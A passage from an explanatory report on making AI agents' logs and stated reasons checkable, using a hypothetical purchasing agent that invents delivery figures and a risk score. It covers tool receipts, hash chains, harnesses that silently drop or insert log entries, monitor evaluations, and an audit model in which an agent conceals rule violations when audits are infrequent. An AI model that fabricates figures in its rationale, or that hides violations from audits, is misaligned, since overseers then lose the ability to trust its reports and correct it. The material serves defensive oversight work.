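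To test this, Jin and colleagues split final answers into single claims and measured how many they could support from the evidence each system provided. The share was 87.6% for their system and between 59.5% and 78.5% for ordinary agents that run code. Their system leads GPT-5.4, the ordinary agent with the best-supported claims, by 9 points. The 14-point lead they highlight is over the ordinary agent with the best overall task score.

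Well-supported claims do not guarantee a useful answer. When Jin and colleagues left out one stage of training, the share of supported claims rose to 95%, while the score on a set of questions about tables fell from 74% to 6%. They tested only on benchmarks and did not study human readers.

The software requires only that the result exists before the agent attaches a sentence to it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this enforces "provenance, not semantic truth". An agent could attach the sentence "Supplier B delivered 93.4% of its orders on time" to a result of 77.5%. Combining the two designs would prevent that error, because the software would insert the calculated value into the sentence.

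Correct calculations can still leave readers with a false sense of precision. Komarla (2026), in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, describes a platform that helps lawyers in California look for racial disparities in sentencing. Ordinary code calculates all the statistics, and GPT-5-mini only writes the report. Human evaluators and a model judge scored 30 reports from 0 to 1 on several criteria. The reports did worst at explaining sample size, scoring about 0.6 with the human evaluators and 0.5 with the model judge. They often gave the size of each group without explaining how a small group affects the reliability of the result.

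This matters because some of the results were very uncertain. One comparison of sentences for drug crimes had an odds ratio of 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.38, so one group's odds of the outcome could plausibly have been anywhere from less than a tenth to more than twice the other's. Komarla has not yet studied how lawyers use the reports but plans to.

Komarla considered having software write the text from fixed templates but estimated that covering every combination of results would take 16,384 templates. A purchasing log is much simpler, and one template could produce "31 of 40 orders on time (77.5%, 95% interval 62% to 89%)" for any supplier. The model would choose only which supplier to describe.

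### The supplier entry under each design

Suppose the database program returns four values to the purchasing agent: supplier B's 40 orders, its 31 on-time deliveries, and the quotes of 100 and 88. The table shows what would happen to each number in the original log entry if the agent followed the format.

| In the log | Proof-Carrying Numbers | Pointers with arithmetic | Stored calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
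| 1,240 orders | Warning | Replaced by 40 | Replaced by 40 |
| 93.4% on time | No check mark | Replaced by 77.5% | Replaced by 77.5% |
| 12% cheaper | No check mark, although correct | 12% | 12% |
| Risk score 0.18 | No check mark | No field to point to | Depends on the formula |
| Confidence 94% | No check mark | No field to point to | No calculation to store |

Proof-Carrying Numbers would give none of the five a check mark. That is right for four of them, but the fifth, 12%, is correct, and a reader couldn't tell it from the invented risk score. Solatorio leaves ratios and totals for future work. Until then, the company could have its database program calculate the on-time rate and the price difference and return both as claims.

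The other two designs would correct the count and the rate, but they would also carry out a badly chosen calculation. For example, if the agent divided the price difference by supplier B's quote, the log would wrongly show supplier B as 13.6% cheaper.

The risk score is harder to control. An agent could define risk as 0.8 times the share of late orders, which gives exactly 0.18. Anyone could then trace the score fully back to real deliveries and rerun the calculation, even though nobody at the company had chosen the formula. The reviewer could at least see the formula and object to it. A stricter company could accept risk scores only from formulas it had approved in advance.

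The agent could also type its 94% into the stored code as a constant. The software should label such a value as the model's own estimate, so the reviewer doesn't mistake it for a calculated probability.

A company could be stricter with its logs than the World Bank is with its chatbot and refuse to save any entry that contains a number without a source. This might backfire, as strict answer formats did in the tests by Guo and colleagues, because an agent that needs an identifier for every number may attach any identifier that gets the entry saved. The format should therefore let the agent state explicitly that no data exists. None of these papers tests such a rule, or any of the three designs, on the logs of agents that make purchases or payments.

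## Action logs that do not depend on the agent's own account

Checking a number against a stored value is useful only if the agent could not have written that value itself. To ensure this, a company can have a program outside the model record every tool call, along with its result, time and authorization. The model still writes its rationale, but each factual claim must cite one of these entries.

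### One entry, field by field

Suppose entry 1 in the purchasing agent's log holds supplier B's delivery record, entry 2 holds the two quotes, and entry 3 is the purchase. Entry 3 might look like this:

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 3 | Logging program |
| Time | 5 March, 10:02:14 | Logging program's clock |
| Agent version | Purchasing agent 2.4 | Company's configuration |
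| Tool | Place order | Model's request |
| Arguments | Supplier B, one batch, price 88 | Model's request |
| Result | Order confirmed | Purchasing system |
| Authorization | A manager approved one batch from supplier A or B for up to 100 | Authorization server |
| Previous digest | 155 | Logging program |
| Digest | 991 | Logging program |

The digests are codes that help reveal later changes. The third column is included because a single entry can contain values from several writers, including the model.

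OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out an action's arguments and results, and a log entry is much less useful without them. According to Zhao, the minimum fields in AIMS, a draft internet standard for agents' identities and permissions, include the requested action but not arguments such as an email's recipient. A purchasing log that met only this minimum could record an order without the supplier or the price.

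The authorization in entry 3 covers either supplier, so the manager did not have to approve the final choice. Zhao considers such broader approvals acceptable if they clearly define what they cover, and warns that approving every action separately may encourage automation bias. In this example the manager gave her approval before the agent wrote its rationale, so the false order count could not have influenced her, but nobody reviewed the choice of supplier.

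The rationale then becomes entry 4: "Supplier B delivered 31 of 40 orders on time (entry 1) and is 12% cheaper (entry 2)." The logging program can reject a reference to an entry that doesn't exist, and other software can check the values.

### Signed receipts and hash chains

A tool receipt is a signed record of one tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes a system in which the program that runs the tool creates the receipt and signs it with a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that did not happen.

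The system was tested on 1,800 constructed answers, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. It detected 94.2% of references to made-up tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Errors that agents make on their own may be harder to detect.

In the receipt format the paper prints, the signature covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the time, and digests of the input and output. Someone could therefore change the result count from 40 to 1,240 without invalidating the signature, although the paper claims otherwise. A reviewer would need the full tool output to notice, so a company should sign every field. The system also uses the same key to create and check signatures, so an outside auditor who could check a receipt could also forge one. Public-key signatures avoid this problem.

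Signatures protect individual receipts, while a hash chain ties entries together. A digest, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from some data. In a hash chain, each entry's digest also depends on the digest of the entry before it. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version is easy to check by hand. Add the counts and prices in an entry to the previous digest, multiply by 37, and keep the last three digits:

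$$d_n = \left[37 \times (d_{n-1} + \text{sum of the entry's numbers})\right] \bmod 1000$$

The chain starts from zero, so the digest of entry 1 is 627, the last three digits of 37 × (40 + 31) = 2,627.

| Entry | Numbers in the entry | Original digest | Digest if 40 becomes 1,240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Delivery record | 40 orders, 31 on time | 627 | 027 |
| 2. Quotes | 100 and 88 | 155 | 955 |
| 3. Purchase | 88 | 991 | 591 |

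If someone changes 40 to 1,240 but leaves the stored digests alone, entry 1 no longer matches its digest. If they also correct that digest, entry 2 no longer matches. The toy version would miss a change to 41 orders with 30 on time, because the sum stays the same. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute with the same digest.

Someone who controls the whole log can still alter it and recalculate every digest, which keeps the chain consistent. A reviewer could detect the change only if another party had kept the original final digest, 991, or if the digests were signed with a key that the editor does not have. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, found such protection in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

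### False and missing entries in an intact log

An intact chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the program created it, but not that the entries were true. If the purchasing agent writes a false count of "1,240 orders" in entry 4, the chain protects that count just as it protects the real quotes.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log kept by the harness of Aider, a programming tool. The harness is the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. The researchers made the harness omit one of the model's replies from the log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

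A harness can also lose information by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in those logs indicated a gap. A log can therefore be incomplete even when the system records it rather than the agent.

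Zhao proves more generally that if the agent and the team that runs it write all the records, no check of those records can establish that every action followed the rules, because the agent or the team could leave out a violation and the records would look the same. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, a signed log that passes verification lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The extra email does not prove that the agent broke a rule, since a person may have used the same account.

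As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second log, kept outside the harness, that recorded all messages between the harness and the model, every process the harness started, and every file it changed. A program then compared the two logs in both directions. Using rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations in logs from GPT-5.5 runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier set of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 detected only 49% of alterations from the harness's log alone.

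The company that runs the second log could falsify it too, but model providers keep their own copies of the messages. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the second log.

None of the 16 agent frameworks examined had a log that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen had no protected log at all, and the other three had only one that the framework itself wrote. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16.

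Purchasing departments already have independent records. In three-way matching, an auditor compares the purchase order, the supplier's invoice and the delivery receipt. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* argues, from theory rather than experiment, that an outside firm with its own rule-based matching program would always detect a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. Matching would not expose the false delivery rate, because the order itself was genuine.

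A complete and accurate log shows when each number first appeared, but not which reason led the agent to make the purchase. If the log also contains the model version and the full instructions, it has the data needed to rerun the decision with one value changed.

### Provenance standards

Companies that want to combine records from several systems need a common format for describing where a value came from. The best-known is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. It describes data as entities, the steps that use or produce data as activities, and the people, organizations or programs responsible as agents. In the supplier example, the on-time rate of 77.5% is an entity, the calculation that produced it from the order table is an activity, and the database program is an agent. PROV-AGENT, an extension published in 2025, adds types for prompts, model responses and tool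 use, so that a record can link an AI agent's decision to the data the model received.

PROV describes these links but does not verify them. If a model wrote that "1,240 orders" came from the order table, the record could follow the standard and still be false. The software that runs the query should therefore create the link.

According to Zhao, two formal standards for AI logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were close to completion in September 2026. Zhao could not read either draft, but found that the other available guidance did not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, reached a similar conclusion about rules relevant to drug development. Many of the documents they reviewed mention audit trails, but few define how to reconstruct an agent's steps from planning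 to final output.

### Organizing evidence for a monitor

A complete log can be too long for a reviewer to find the decisions that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether organizing the log first helps a model that monitors the agent. Ordinary software builds what the paper calls an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. It gives an identifier to each paragraph the agent wrote and to each tool call with its result, then groups the items from the same request and links related requests. The monitor reads this organized version and cites the identifiers as evidence.

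The most relevant of the three tests used 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. The monitor saw the session up to the objection and had to identify the decision that the user most needed to check. Two model judges scored its answer from 0 to 1. The table also shows how often the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence, for five of the eight models tested.

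| Monitor | Correct evidence cited, raw log | With graph | Decision score, raw log | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% | 60% | 0.378 | 0.480 |
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 61% | 0.420 | 0.505 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 61% | 0.480 | 0.493 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54% | 58% | 0.513 | 0.508 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% | 37% | 0.258 | 0.280 |

All eight models cited correct evidence more often with the graph, and their average rose from 50.5% to 56.4% of sessions. Any single model's gain, which ranged from 3 to 12 sessions out of 100, could be chance, but the fact that all eight improved makes the overall benefit more credible. Even with the graph, the monitors cited no correct evidence in more than 40% of sessions.

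Some scores did not improve with the graph. GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse at identifying the decision and at providing a full set of evidence for it. As a monitor looking for requirements missing from a document, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly worse at identifying them and at asking useful questions about them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same with and without the graph at explaining how a program's behaviour had changed.

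The graph reduced false alarms in most cases, but they sometimes remained common. In a test on real sessions, half of which contained nothing the user needed to check, GLM-5.3's false-alarm rate fell from 36% to 16%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 88% to 84%. On altered programs, Luna's rate rose from 52% to 58%.

The graph is also weak for auditing because it treats the agent's own paragraphs as evidence alongside tool results. A company could fix this by labelling each piece of evidence with who or what wrote it and accepting only entries recorded by the system as support for a number.

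### Why more audits can catch fewer violations

A company that can't review every entry might check a random sample. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model how an agent would respond if it understood the audits and could hide evidence. Their model applies to agents that weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the risk of a penalty, so it does not cover most of the invented numbers discussed so far, which an agent can produce without any plan to deceive.

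In a hypothetical example, an agent gains 20 points in its training objective by breaking a rule and loses 100 if it is caught. An audit detects 90% of violations if the agent doesn't hide them and 30% if it gives up 9 points to hide them.

| Share of actions audited | Expected cost of an open violation | Expected cost of a concealed violation | Agent's best choice | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
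| 10% | 9 | 12 | Violate openly | 9% |
| 20% | 18 | 15 | Violate and conceal | 6% |
| 40% | 36 | 21 | Follow the rule | None to catch |

Doubling the audit rate from 10% to 20% lowers the share of violations caught, and a company that looked only at the number caught might think the agent had improved. At 40%, the agent would lose more points for either kind of violation than the 20 it would gain.

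To deter a violation, the audit rate must exceed

$$\frac{\text{gain} - \text{cost of concealment}}{\text{chance of detection in an audit} \times \text{penalty}}$$

for every level of concealment the agent could choose. In the example, this is 20/90 or 22% for an open violation, and 11/30 or 37% for a concealed one. If the penalty were 1,000 points, auditing just under 4% of actions would be enough. A developer can set such a penalty because it writes the training objective.

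A larger penalty does not help if concealment destroys all the evidence, because the chance of detection is then zero and the agent gains 11 points however often the company audits it. This is the strongest argument for keeping the log where the agent cannot change it. Rare audits also fail if the agent can find out in advance which actions the company will check.

Another way to deter violations is to reward the agent for stopping and reporting that it cannot complete the task within the rules. If it earned 12 points for doing so, a violation would gain it only 8 points more, less than the 9 points it would lose by concealing the violation. The agent would still gain from open violations unless the company audited about 9% of actions.

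These results come from an economic model, not from measurements of real agents. A company that buys an agent usually can't change the agent's training objective, but it can control who can edit the logs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only orders parts would normally fall outside this class. Four articles matter most for logs and human oversight:

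| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, usually the developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls, normally for at least six months |
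| 26 | Deployer, the organization using the system | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months |

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit. Zhao gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

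The four articles do not require an agent's stated reasons to be verifiable. Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim about an agent, or who must write them. A false rationale would satisfy the retention rule if it were kept for six months. Article 14 is meant to help people interpret a system's output, but a log entry that a manager clicked "approve" does not show that she understood the output.

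Article 86 gives some people affected by a high-risk system's decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not include a test for whether the explanation is faithful. A company that wants checkable reasons will have to choose its own standard, such as requiring every number in a rationale to point to a system-recorded entry.

### Storage, privacy and reviewers' time

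Storage is the smallest of these drawbacks. The second log that Dai and colleagues tested needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the harness's own records, and took up 2.78 times as much the way they stored it. A company whose agents make a million tool calls a year, with 10 kilobytes of records for each, would have 10 gigabytes of ordinary logs and a second log of 11 to 28 gigabytes. The delay is also minor. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and adding a tamper-evident record took a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

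Privacy is harder to protect, because the arguments and results that make an entry useful may include customers' names, messages or medical details. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on what a company can collect and keep. Zhao recommends that the independent record contain only the fields needed to check the claim, and that companies limit who can see it and how long it is kept. A purchasing log may need the number of orders and the delivery dates but not the name of each driver.

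Storing only digests would expose less information, but a reviewer could not read the original values. Anyone could also guess a short value such as "40 orders" by computing the digests of likely numbers. It is better to keep the full data in a separate store and include a random value in each digest. The company can later delete the personal data without breaking the chain, although it can then no longer recheck that entry.

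Reviewers' time is probably the main constraint. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents produce intermediate actions faster than people can meaningfully review them. AI-assisted review can also run into limits. Hall and Thompson report that METR needed OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute for its AI-assisted investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Review takes even more work when several agents share a task. Australian government guidance, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), warns that the full reasoning behind a decision may then not be in any single log.

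A program can do much of the comparison. For each log format in their test, Dai and colleagues needed a rule of only 15 to 26 lines to split the log into comparable pieces, plus a short list of exceptions. The company could run a similar program on every purchase and send a reviewer only the orders with a missing entry, a price above the approved limit, or a number that does not match its source. The reviewer would still have to judge whether buying from supplier B made sense, but would not have to search the whole log to find that the order count was 40.
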